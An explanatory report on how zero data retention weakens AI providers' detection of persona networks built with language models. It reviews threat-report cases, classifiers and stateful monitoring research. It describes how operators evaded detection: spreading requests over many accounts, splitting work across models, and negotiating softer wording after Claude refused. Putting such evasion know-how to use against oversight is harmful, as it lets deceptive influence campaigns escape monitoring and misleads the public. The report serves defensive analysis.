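# Zero data retention and the detection of AI-generated persona networks

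## What is a persona network, and what does zero data retention remove?

A persona network is a set of fake online identities that one operator runs and presents as independent people. Each identity has a name, a biography and often a photograph, and the operator posts through all of them to make one opinion look like the opinion of many people. Some operators now write this material with large language models. The company that runs the model (the provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) can therefore sometimes detect a network while the operator is still producing the material, mostly by comparing many requests that look harmless individually. A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement makes that comparison harder because the provider does not keep the text of a customer's requests or the model's answers after responding, apart from listed exceptions.

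The older word for this kind of fake account is sockpuppet. *An Army of Me* (2017), by Kumar and colleagues, defines a sockpuppet as any account whose owner has at least one other account, and calls the owner a puppetmaster. The researchers found 1,623 groups of sockpuppets, with 3,656 accounts in total, in nine online discussion communities. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) adds the condition that the owner runs the accounts at the same time, which excludes people who replace a banned account with a new one. Both definitions include harmless cases, such as someone with one account for work and another for a hobby. A persona network also requires an operator who wants readers to believe that the accounts belong to different people.

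Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates a persona network with a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of a country and that all push the same political view for a week. One operator whose account Anthropic removed was running about a thousand. Anthropic points out that a social media site usually sees an operation only once its posts are circulating, while the AI provider may see the planning and drafting. The provider can't see what the operator does with the text after taking it elsewhere.

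Suppose a consultant wants the port town of Westhaven to appear to oppose a new harbour toll. On Monday the consultant asks a model for short biographies of twelve residents, "for a marketing workshop". On Tuesday the consultant asks for a sixty-word post in the voice of one of them, a retired ferry mechanic who thinks the toll will hurt small boats. On Wednesday the consultant pastes in that post and asks for a friendly reply from a nurse who agrees but worries about parking. These requests resemble ordinary ones from marketers, who ask for customer profiles every day, and novelists, who ask for dialogue. The wrongdoing lies in how the consultant uses the text, and the provider's only hint of it is that the same twelve residents recur across requests with the same complaint.

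### The path of one request

Suppose the consultant uses a copywriting app. The consultant, who types the request, is the end user. The company behind the app is the customer, because it holds the account with the provider. Its server receives the request about the ferry mechanic, adds its own standing instructions (on tone or length, say), and attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. The server then sends all of this to the provider, which checks the key, runs its automated safety checks, has the model write the post, and returns it. The app shows the post to the consultant and may save a copy.

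This exchange produces content and account metadata. Content consists of the prompts sent to the model and the responses it returns. The prompt comes from the end user and the app, and the response comes from the provider's machines, but the app's company and the provider both have the prompt and the response at least briefly. Account metadata consists of records that contain no prompts or responses, such as billing details, times, volumes and network addresses. OpenAI calls much the same thing "system data" and includes account information, usage statistics, billing information and support requests in it.

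But the provider's account metadata describes the copywriting company and includes little about the consultant. The app receives the consultant's email address, payment card and home network address at sign-up and login, and it doesn't need to pass them on. When the app's server calls the provider, the provider receives the server's network address. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic rejects calls that come straight from a browser under ZDR, so a customer with a web application has to send them from its own back end. If the consultant had opened an account directly with the provider, the end user and the customer would be the same person, and the billing record would at least point to the right one.

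Apps can narrow this gap with a safety identifier, a stable string that the app assigns to each end user and sends with every request. SpaceXSI's *Security*, the developer documentation for the Grok models, asks for a scrambled version of the app's internal user number, never an email address or a name. If a request breaks the rules, SpaceXSI can attribute it to one unnamed end user rather than to everyone who shares the key. OpenAI recommends the same mechanism for tracing activity to an individual but doesn't require it. Without an identifier, the requests for the twelve residents of Westhaven arrive mixed in with those of everyone else who uses the app.

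### Logs, classifiers and comparisons

By default, many providers keep content for a while after answering. An abuse-monitoring log is a provider's temporary record of content and classifier results, which it uses to enforce its usage rules. OpenAI generates these logs for all use of its API (the channel through which other companies' software reaches its models). It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. SpaceXSI stores all requests and responses in encrypted form for 30 days, in case it suspects abuse, and then deletes them automatically. Anthropic's "standard" setting is also 30 days, and customers must accept it to use "covered models", which Anthropic considers capable enough to need the rule.

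A provider can promise not to train on customers' data and still store it. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but it still records that data in the abuse-monitoring log. SpaceXSI says that it never trains on API inputs or outputs without explicit permission and that it stores them for 30 days. "We do not train on your data" therefore doesn't mean that the provider has no copy. Only the storage matters for detecting persona networks, because a provider can search a log that it never uses for training.

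The simplest safety check is a request-level classifier, which automatically scores one request and its response without using earlier ones, so it needs no log. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, evaluates prompts and responses in real time and filters out content that exceeds the threshold set for each type of harm. Such a classifier works well when the text itself is harmful, but a request for the opinions of a retired ferry mechanic contains very little for it to score.

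Cross-request detection looks for misuse by comparing requests across time, sessions or accounts. Microsoft's version is called "abuse pattern capture". It bases a score on how often and how severely classifiers have flagged a customer's content, and on signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get around the model's restrictions through prompts. A high score can lead to review by another AI model and then, if that model's confidence is too low, by a Microsoft employee.

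A provider can make this kind of comparison in two ways, and the difference matters for ZDR because only the second needs stored text. It can add up classifier results, or it can compare the requests themselves and find, for example, that forty posts in twelve voices make the same three points about a harbour toll. Adding up results will find a customer who keeps trying forbidden things, but it will probably miss the consultant, whose requests raised no flags.

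### What zero data retention deletes, and what it leaves running

Providers word the ZDR promise slightly differently. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request. Anthropic does not store them "at rest", meaning on a disk or other lasting storage, after returning the response. SpaceXSI never writes them to disk. All three promises allow the provider's machines to read the prompt, because the model cannot answer it otherwise.

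Content can also be stored outside the abuse-monitoring log, because some features depend on it, such as letting a user resume a conversation the next day. OpenAI calls this second store "application state" and offers two levels of restriction. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs but doesn't affect the storage features. ZDR also keeps content out of the logs, and it overrides any request to store a response through the main text endpoints. SpaceXSI disables several features under ZDR, including stored conversations, uploaded files and batch jobs, and for that reason advises most customers against enabling it.

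ZDR leaves a good deal in place. Request-level classifiers still run, because they work while the content is passing through. Anthropic still retains the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI's exclusion applies to customer content, and the company lists classifier outputs separately, as metadata derived from content. Billing, times and volumes stay on record. Providers can also keep some content under ZDR, mainly where their systems have flagged it or the law requires it.

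The agreement binds only the provider, so the copywriting company may keep every draft the consultant wrote for years. OpenAI makes customers who enable ZDR responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules, which puts the duty to check for violations on the company that still has the text. A small software company may not have the staff or the inclination to search its users' drafts for fake townspeople.

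In the Westhaven example, a provider under ZDR still knows a month later how many requests the copywriting company sent and when, and it may have unremarkable classifier results for them. It cannot retrieve the twelve biographies or compare the posts. If a social media company has meanwhile exposed the twelve accounts and sends over their names, a provider with an ordinary 30-day log could search for those names and, if it did so before the prompts were deleted, find the account that produced them. Under ZDR it has no stored prompts to search. ZDR therefore removes the provider's chance to notice the pattern itself and its chance to follow up when somebody else does.

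### Never received, not kept, not read

When people say that a provider "can't see" a customer's data, they may be describing any of three situations, each of which allows a different amount of detection.

In some cases, such as the consultant's home address, the company never receives the information. OpenAI also doesn't receive the conversations when a business uses its models through Azure, because Microsoft runs the models and does not make the prompts or responses available to OpenAI. Any checking therefore falls to Microsoft. In November 2026, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI was testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models were processing them. A company using it could not run even a request-level classifier unless the classifier itself worked inside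 the shielded process.

Under ZDR, by contrast, the provider receives the content but is not allowed to keep it. In Microsoft's version, called modified abuse monitoring, the company stops storing prompts and responses for human review, but its automated systems may still examine them as they pass through. If those systems find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. OpenAI says its existing ZDR-compatible systems evaluate each interaction individually, and acknowledges that some serious risks may show only across several interactions.

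The last possibility is that the provider keeps the content but bars its staff from reading it. OpenAI reserves the right to move a ZDR customer to such an arrangement for particular models after written notice. It then stores the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Because the content is stored, software can again compare requests. In a similar arrangement, the logs stay with the customer and the provider's software scans them there. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic put a system of this kind into public beta in November 2026. According to Metz, Anthropic gets an alert when the software finds a possible problem, but no access to the text that triggered it.

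Microsoft warns its customers that detection may be less accurate when no human reviews the content. This seems likely to affect the detection of persona networks, because a novelist writing dialogue for twelve townspeople and a consultant posing as twelve real ones can send very similar requests. Telling them apart may take a person who can read the drafts and ask what they are for.

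## What evidence has exposed persona networks?

Between February and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published five threat reports, which are public accounts of misuse that a company has found and stopped. They describe eighteen influence operations, or covert efforts to steer public opinion, and most of the operators invented people to speak for them. The companies seldom state which records their investigators opened, but readers can often infer this from the evidence they present. If a company quotes a user's prompts or counts the headlines a user generated, it had the text when it investigated, but it may not have needed the text if it points to matching articles on public websites.

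### Batches, templates and reused files

Over several sessions, one person in Kenya asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for batches of exactly fifty tweets about national politics. Anthropic found that this operator supplied the subject, talking points and hashtags, and told the model to make the posts look like spontaneous remarks from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. Even one of these requests is more suspicious than anything the Westhaven consultant typed, because it asks for fifty posts at once and says they should not look like a campaign.

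The Kenyan operator used the same template, word for word, for political content and for promoting shops, and had a promotional announcement rewritten as tweets that appeared to come from customers. The format was therefore not enough to distinguish political work from marketing. Anthropic learned more by reading several sessions together, which showed that the same playbook was used to boost the government and undermine its rivals. It judged this consistent with a single coordinated election effort, but could not identify the organisation responsible.

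One person in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District rotated through 29 Claude accounts, using a program that each time requested fifteen headlines, three detailed false stories and fifteen prompts for an image generator. The stories favoured the Awami League, which has been out of power since the July 2024 uprising, and the operator meant them for video livestreams aimed at rural supporters who read little. The operation was closer to a fake newsroom than to a network of fake residents, but a provider faces much the same problem in detecting it. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. That is about a hundred sets, or three or four per account if the operator spread them evenly, so no single account would necessarily have looked busy.

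Anthropic also quotes the operator's remark that "no one knows the news is fake", so it clearly had some of the text. It doesn't explain how it tied the 29 accounts together. The identical packages or account metadata could have linked them, and the metadata would have survived under zero data retention.

Anthropic traced one case, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It involved only one account, whose operator ran about 300 fake influencer profiles, set up a front organisation that copied a real Swiss one, and ghost-wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The operator had also given Claude a standing "doctrine file", which set out the same mission in hundreds of sessions, to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, around the world. Two unrelated customers are unlikely to write the same mission statement, so reused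 text like this is strong evidence of a common operator. In this case the activity was already linked because it came from one account, and the file mainly helped to show that the influencers, the front organisation and the testimony belonged to one campaign.

Anthropic reports that operators increasingly put their instructions in files that persist between sessions, as an Iranian exile group did with a shared AI agent. This may help a request-level classifier, even under zero data retention, because the provider's checks cover the instruction file along with the day's innocuous request.

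### Operators who described their own work

The evidence in the Malaysian case came from software more than from posts. Anthropic traced the account to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to a platform for manipulating elections. The operator had Claude build tools that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies, managed about a thousand fake accounts on the social network X, and tracked their likes and views. One setting controlled how many artificial views each politician should receive, and one request was for a million views for the sitting prime minister. An investigator could understand the purpose of that request without comparing it with others.

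Claude refused some of the Malaysian operator's requests, and once identified a document as material for political defamation. The operator negotiated softer wording and kept building. Those refusals would have happened under zero data retention too. Anthropic says its "internal detections" found the account but doesn't say whether the refusals triggered them.

OpenAI's investigators have found several operations through office paperwork. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an early example, a network that OpenAI named Sneer Review. Its operators generated both posts and replies to them to imitate real discussion. They also used OpenAI's tools to write a performance review detailing how they had set up and run the operation. OpenAI found that the network's behavior on social media closely matched the review.

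OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", run by operators in the People's Republic of China. The operators wrote prompts in Chinese and asked for short English comments, in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, complaining that data centres were pushing up household electricity bills. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, to encourage a former police officer to criticise the country. Many real Americans hold the view about electricity bills, and the operators posted the comments alongside links to genuine news stories, so one comment would have proved little. But the operators also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which discussed building lifelike personas and having accounts interact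 to amplify a message. OpenAI concluded that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

The most extensive internal records of a persona network come from one ChatGPT account, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who later became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other status reports mentioned some 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the teams ran on their own machines. The posts that OpenAI traced online did not appear to come from its own models.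 Searching OpenAI's logs for AI-written personas would therefore have found almost nothing, even though the status reports in one account described the whole programme.

A document like this can incriminate its author in a single request, so it is the kind of evidence most likely to remain detectable under zero data retention. A classifier that recognised a report on fake accounts could flag it while the request was being processed. Confirming the report's claims is harder because the author may be lying. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a later Russian case in which the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could claim credit for, even if they had played no part. OpenAI could not corroborate everything in the operators' reports to their superiors.

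Investigators check such claims by searching public sources for distinctive details from the text. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the Takaichi status report and found it on several platforms from late October 2025, alongside memes consistent with the plan. It also recognised the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall" in one prompt as the logo of a website it had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024. Both checks depended on someone being able to reread the prompts. If OpenAI had kept only a record that a classifier had flagged them, it would have had no hashtag to search for.

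### Matching drafts to public posts

Many of OpenAI's findings come from searching online for text that its model generated and recording which accounts posted it. The clearest example is "Fish Food", an operation linked to the Russian media network Rybar. A user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57, a gap that OpenAI attributed mainly to the accounts' follower counts.

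A request for seven tweets is ordinary, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for six apparently unconnected accounts posting text from the same batch. OpenAI could not establish how the text reached them. The evidence depends on matching the batch in the provider's records to the posts on X. Without the batch, an outside observer would see only six people expressing the same opinion. The provider must keep the model's answer as well as the user's prompt, because the answer contains the wording it searches for.

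The same method works on biographies. In OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025), the company matched generated profiles and posts to X accounts of people who claimed to be journalists and geopolitical analysts. They said they worked for three organisations that the operators had separately described as fronts for collecting intelligence. Biographies are useful to investigators because a persona may keep the same one for months, whereas its posts move down the timeline within hours.

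The drafts often lead to something much larger that the model did not write. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Users in Russia had generated posts promoting the institute's articles, which then appeared under the institute's name and under the names of seemingly ordinary users who were probably fake. The articles did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it credited to the wrong people. A former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center confirmed part of this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The institute's website listed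 at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

Anyone with a search engine could have discovered that the articles were copied. The prompts revealed the connection to Russia, because the users wrote in Russian and told the model to remove linguistic traces of Russian. Under zero data retention, the institute might still have looked fraudulent, but it would have been harder to tell who was promoting it.

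The French case has strong public evidence. Anthropic linked the operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency that apparently took whichever political side its clients paid for. The agency ran about 70 fake news websites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the stories. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes, with the tone adjusted for each region's readers. The agency had registered the web addresses within a ten-week period and hosted all the sites on shared infrastructure. A researcher without access to Claude could have used those facts to show that the sites had one owner.

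Anthropic also had the prompts, which all specified the same output structure, similar formatting and three or four internal links per article. The account's operator used Claude to rewrite real news stories with opposite slants for different audiences. Anthropic could use the prompts to link the network to a particular account and ban that account. The public evidence alone would have been enough to expose the websites, but Anthropic could not have used it to identify which customer to ban.

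Sometimes investigators have only public evidence to link accounts to a network. While investigating a second Chinese cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI found X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected them to the cluster because they reposted its material, quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within hours of the cluster's accounts, and were created in the same few months. Retention settings didn't affect this step, but they mattered earlier, when OpenAI had to identify the cluster's own X accounts by matching their posts to generated text.

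### Tips from other companies and researchers

Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with an outside tip. The Kenyan investigation followed a warning from OpenAI about a returning offender on OpenAI's own platform. The other tip came from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary organisation. It concerned a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce material for a local radio station. The researchers also helped to identify the people involved, which Anthropic could not easily have done from the prompts. OpenAI similarly found "No Bell", an operation that praised Russia to African readers, after a lead from Meta.

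"No Bell" shows why a tip can be more useful than OpenAI's or Meta's own data. A ChatGPT user generated posts for Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. Meta could see who administered the pages, while OpenAI could see the drafts and instructions in Russian that the user attributed to a manager. The user also generated long articles, many of which appeared on African news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research register and found no record of him. His photograph also appeared on an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Meta removed the pages, and OpenAI banned the account.

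Companies need tips partly because operators divide their work among several models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said it was increasingly finding operators who appeared to do this. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and the Bangladeshi operator's image prompts probably went to another company's model, because Claude could not generate images. Each provider then sees only part of the operation, and that part may look harmless.

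Under ZDR, how useful a tip is to a provider depends on what it contains. The provider can check an email address or a network address against its account metadata. If the tip contains only the names of fake people or the text of their posts, the provider can only watch for them from then on, as in the Westhaven example, which helps if the operator is still active. Anthropic doesn't say what OpenAI passed on about the Kenyan operator, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether that tip would have been usable under ZDR. All Eyes on Wagner probably supplied names or published text, since outside researchers don't usually see billing records.

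Ordinary retention also limits what investigators can recover. CNA reported that the fake journalists in an Iranian operation placed their articles between July 2025 and October 2026. A 30-day log would have held only the last month of the campaign's API requests, unless the provider had flagged some and kept them for longer. If a tip doesn't arrive quickly, the default setting has much the same effect as ZDR.

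In MIT Technology Review's *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024), two specialists in influence operations praised OpenAI's first report on such misuse of AI, which covered five networks. They argued that disclosure and data sharing should become normal across the industry, and noted that X had stopped publishing its own disclosures after Elon Musk bought it. Many of the accounts in the 2026 cases posted on X, so the lack of disclosures probably deprives AI providers of useful leads.

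### The cases side by side

The last column of the table below assumes that each operator worked through a customer with a ZDR agreement and that no request was flagged and kept under an exception. This differs from what happened in the OpenAI cases, which involved ChatGPT accounts, because ordinary ChatGPT accounts have no ZDR agreement. "Span" is the number of requests or provider accounts over which the signal extended, not counting fake social media profiles.

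| Case | Signal | Span | First lead | What ZDR would have removed (author's inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency, Anthropic | Uniform output format; near-identical public articles; shared hosting | One account | Continuing investigation of influence operations; public articles | The link from the websites to the account. The links among the websites would remain. |
| Malaysian election platform, Anthropic | Requests for software to run fake accounts | One account | Internal detection | Later reading of the code and documents. One request could still trigger a flag. |
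| Bangladeshi operator, Anthropic | Identical packages of false news | 29 accounts | Internal investigation | Comparison of packages across accounts. Links through metadata could remain. |
| Kenyan operator, Anthropic | Batches of 50 tweets from one template | One account, several sessions | Tip from OpenAI | The search through past batches after the tip. |
| UAE-directed operation, Anthropic | One doctrine file | One account, hundreds of sessions | Internal investigation | The history joining the influencers, front organisation and testimony. |
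| "Data Center Bandwagon", OpenAI | Work reports; comments matched to posts on X | Many accounts | Not stated | The match with X, and the reports as documents to reread. |
| International Burke Institute, OpenAI | Generated posts promoting one website | Many accounts | Investigation of AI-generated posts | The link to users in Russia. The copied articles would remain visible. |
| "Fish Food", OpenAI | Seven tweets from one prompt, six of them found on X | One request | Not stated | Proof that six X accounts drew on one batch. |
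| "No Bell", OpenAI | Drafts for fake news pages and an invented expert | One account | Tip from Meta | The search for matching drafts after the tip. |
| Takaichi campaign, OpenAI | A refused plan, then a status report on it | One account, about two weeks | Not stated | The comparison of plan and report. Either could still trigger a flag. |

In most rows, zero data retention would still have left grounds for suspicion, but the provider would have lost the main means of finding out how large the operation was and who else belonged to it. The Malaysian software and the Takaichi report were blatant enough for a good request-level classifier to catch, and the French websites could be identified from public evidence. "Fish Food" is different because its one known batch of tweets would probably have raised no suspicion when the user requested it.

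The entries under "first lead" are less precise than they look. Anthropic attributes four of its nine cases to "internal investigations", which could mean a classifier alert, a connection to an account it had already banned or an analyst noticing something on X. OpenAI doesn't say how most of its cases began. ZDR would have left more detection in place if most of these leads came from classifiers than if analysts found them by searching stored text.

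### Which cases reach a threat report

A provider can only publish what it could see. Anthropic also warns that it chose its cases because they were notable or new, and that they are not typical misuse. The number of rows in a table like the one above therefore cannot show how common each kind of network is, or how often each kind of evidence would expose undiscovered networks.

Indiscreet operators are probably overrepresented among the networks that have been exposed. The Iranian institutions in Anthropic's report tried to hide their location, but their staff repeatedly told Claude their employers and roles. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers the Russian operation in Latin America and the Iranian fake journalists. In KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson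 University, says that the Russians were using AI as a shortcut in their office work and that this helped to get them caught. Only a minority of their ChatGPT use was for fake material. If their staff had written their own memos, OpenAI would have had much less to find.

Many of the reported operations also had small audiences. Both companies grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for activity confined to a single community on a single platform, to six. Anthropic put the Kenyan network in category one and the French and Malaysian networks in category two. These low ratings may mean that persona networks seldom persuade anyone, or that the companies stopped these ones early, as Anthropic says it did in several cases. The Russian operation in Latin America was the first category five operation that OpenAI had disrupted, rated that high because politicians in several countries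 responded to its fabrications. It reached that level largely by fooling schools, researchers and news outlets, and OpenAI found that planting stories in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did.

Outsiders can check what these networks publish, but only OpenAI can examine the prompts. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake Iranian authors on one website, the Middle East Monitor. This finding supports OpenAI's total of nearly a hundred articles under seven names. CNA reported that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved.

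The reports also generally omit the retention settings of the accounts they describe. Readers can't tell whether any of the API customers had a ZDR agreement, or whether an investigator ever followed up a good tip and found that the content was already gone. Quotations from prompts suggest that the provider kept text in the cases it published. But these cases can't show whether ZDR customers host no persona networks or many, because an investigation that ended for lack of stored prompts would have produced no case study.

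## Why is one request at a time not enough?

Many of the operators in the threat reports gave themselves away by showing a model their work reports or their instructions for running fake accounts. The Westhaven consultant does neither, and any one of the consultant's requests could have come from a novelist. One reason Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives for the company's 30-day rule is that some attacks become visible only across several requests. How much it would help to see the consultant's other requests depends on how rare persona networks are and how strongly each request points to one.

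### Adding up weak evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use here with odds. Odds of 1 to 9,999 mean one persona network for every 9,999 honest accounts. In this form, the rule is:

odds after a request = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of such a request from an account that runs a persona network, divided by its probability from an honest account. A ratio of 1 means the provider can't use the request to distinguish between the two.

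Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that one account in 10,000 runs a persona network, and that such an account is 1.2 times as likely as an honest one to send each request. After one request, the odds that the account runs a network rise from 1:9,999 to 1.2:9,999, a probability of about 0.012%. A provider that suspended every account at this probability would lose about 8,300 honest customers for each network it stopped. A better classifier wouldn't help much with a post as ordinary as the ferry mechanic's.

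If the requests were independent, the provider could multiply the odds by 1.2 for each one. Independent here means that once the provider knows the kind of account, seeing one request doesn't help it predict the next.

| Requests from one account | Odds of a persona network | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 9,999 | 0.012% |
| 10 | 6.2 to 9,999 | 0.06% |
| 25 | 95 to 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 51 | 10,900 to 9,999 | 52% |
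| 76 | 1.04 million to 9,999 | 99% |

The probability that the account is guilty is still under 1% after the first 25 requests, but it reaches about 99% after another 51. The provider can only combine the evidence this way if it keeps some information about earlier requests. Under zero data retention, it has no text from the first 75 requests when the 76th arrives, so unless it has kept some kind of running score, it starts again from odds of 1 to 9,999.

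Using several accounts has much the same effect. Ten requests from one account raise the probability to only about 0.06%, so an operator who spread 76 requests over eight accounts would make each one look almost as innocent as any other account. A provider that could link the eight accounts could treat them as one and bring the probability back to 99%. If it couldn't link them, the probability for each account would stay low, even if the provider had stored every word.

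Real requests are not independent, so they usually add less evidence than the table suggests. Anyone who has just asked for a post by one townsperson, whether a novelist or a consultant, will probably ask for another, so the second request is weaker evidence than the first. If every request after the first multiplied the odds by only 1.02, the provider would need 457 requests to pass even odds, instead of 51. In the extreme case, an app sends the same request fifty times because of a bad connection, and the last forty-nine add no evidence.

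An important exception is that the relation between requests can itself be evidence. Fifty-one scores of 1.2 give the same total whether the requests involve the same twelve residents or fifty-one unrelated characters, so only a provider that compares the texts can use this evidence. Writing style might also help, since *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that AI personas have a very stable style across contexts and suggested that this consistency could make them detectable. But novelists also try to keep a character's voice consistent, so a stable style may be better for linking texts by the same author than for showing the author's purpose.

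### What one request can contain

A single request can produce many posts. The Kenyan operator asked for fifty tweets at a time, and in several sessions had Claude include a button for copying them all. The "Fish Food" tweets that OpenAI found on X also came from a single prompt. In cases like these, a request-level classifier can compare all the posts in the batch with each other, even under ZDR.

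The classifier can also receive a long conversation in a single request. A language model has no built-in memory of earlier turns, so a chat app commonly sends the previous messages again with each new one. The request that includes the thirtieth message may also contain the previous twenty-nine. Even the Westhaven consultant, who worked in separate sessions, pasted the mechanic's post into Wednesday's request for the nurse's reply. That request shows two residents agreeing with each other, which neither post shows alone.

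The classifier can read standing instructions along with each request, and these may reveal even more. In the Emirati case, the operator reused the doctrine file over hundreds of sessions, and it named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. In the Iranian exile group's case, Anthropic found shared memory files with lists of banned words, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection.

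Operators also upload documents. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes one that set out the operators' strategies for influencing public opinion and for setting up accounts that social media companies would not detect. In the example, a single request would bring the odds to about even if a persona network were 10,000 times as likely as an honest account to send it. A plan for evading detection might be evidence that strong, but a request for fifty posts is probably much weaker evidence, since social media managers often draft a month's posts at once.

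The classifier must also be trained to detect this kind of misuse. One trained to recognise malware or weapons instructions could miss fifty cheerful tweets about electricity prices. Some operators also use the model only for the last stage of the work. In the Central African case, Anthropic concluded from the reused templates and standing instructions that the operator had done most of the planning before sending any prompt.

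### Lawful work that looks the same

A game studio might be making a game set in a port town where the residents quarrel about a new harbour toll. Its writers need names, biographies and hundreds of lines of dialogue, and they want the ferry mechanic and the nurse to sound like different people who happen to agree. Their requests could match the consultant's almost word for word. A novelist's requests might too, though there would probably be fewer of them.

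Some researchers have a similar need. A political scientist might ask a model to answer a questionnaire as 500 voters of various ages and incomes, to see how well the answers match a real survey. Others simulate manipulation to study defences against it. *IO Factory* (2026) sets up an artificial social media site where simulated operators run a campaign and simulated civilians read, react to and share the posts. A provider that received only the operators' side of this traffic would have good reason to think it had found a persona network, even though the posts would never reach a real reader.

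Advertising agencies are even harder to judge, because some do both kinds of work. Anthropic says that in two of its nine cases, a working advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside ordinary commercial jobs. The Kenyan operator used the same format for shops, so real politicians' names, campaign hashtags and instructions to sound spontaneous are better clues than the format. But an honest campaign consultant may use politicians' names and campaign hashtags every day.

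Suppose, again for illustration, that one account in 100 lawfully writes in the voices of many invented people. Among a million accounts, there would be 10,000 such accounts and 100 that run persona networks. A detector that recognised this kind of writing perfectly would flag all 10,100, but only about 1% of them would be running persona networks.

Comparing more requests can make this problem worse. The ratio of 1.2 is an average over honest accounts, most of which never invent a character. The game studio's score would rise as quickly as the consultant's did, and after 76 requests the provider would be 99% sure that the studio was running a persona network. To avoid this mistake, the provider would have to compare the consultant with other people who write dialogue, and it may not know who they are.

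In experiments, detectors that accumulate suspicion have had very different false alarm rates. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set several to catch 90% of the attacks in a benchmark built for the study, then tested them on about 1,000 ordinary conversations. Some raised no false alarms. Another wrongly flagged 11.6% of the conversations, or 20% when the researchers set its threshold using paraphrased attacks.

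If the score rises with use, heavy users are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on copying a model by questioning it at length, warns that testing a detector on single queries may understate this risk. The researchers simulated 500 harmless sessions of 50 medical questions each, and their detector wrongly flagged 1.3% of them at one threshold. At a slightly higher threshold, it flagged none of the heavy-use patterns they tried, including a student asking questions in quick succession before an exam. A studio that sends thousands of lines of dialogue a week would be a much harder test.

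### Experiments within one conversation

Several teams have measured how much a monitor improves when it can consider earlier requests. Their experiments mostly concern hacking, dangerous instructions or the copying of AI models, where the attacker needs several answers to complete one forbidden task. In a persona network, each post is already complete and harmless, and only the coordination is deceptive, so these results apply only indirectly.

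*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors on conversations that a language model wrote from 582 harmful tasks, which other researchers had already divided into smaller requests, and 583 harmless ones. With each monitor allowed to wrongly flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations, one that read only the model's current message caught 78% of the harmful ones, and one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

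The 78% suggests that many of the individual steps were suspicious in themselves. In one conversation, for instance, the model drafts an email to steal passwords. A post from the ferry mechanic would give a memoryless monitor much less evidence. The monitor that saw the full conversation also tended to raise the alarm early, often over preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Its first alarm fell between the model's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 17% of the harmful conversations. Preparing a persona network means writing biographies, and novelists start the same way.

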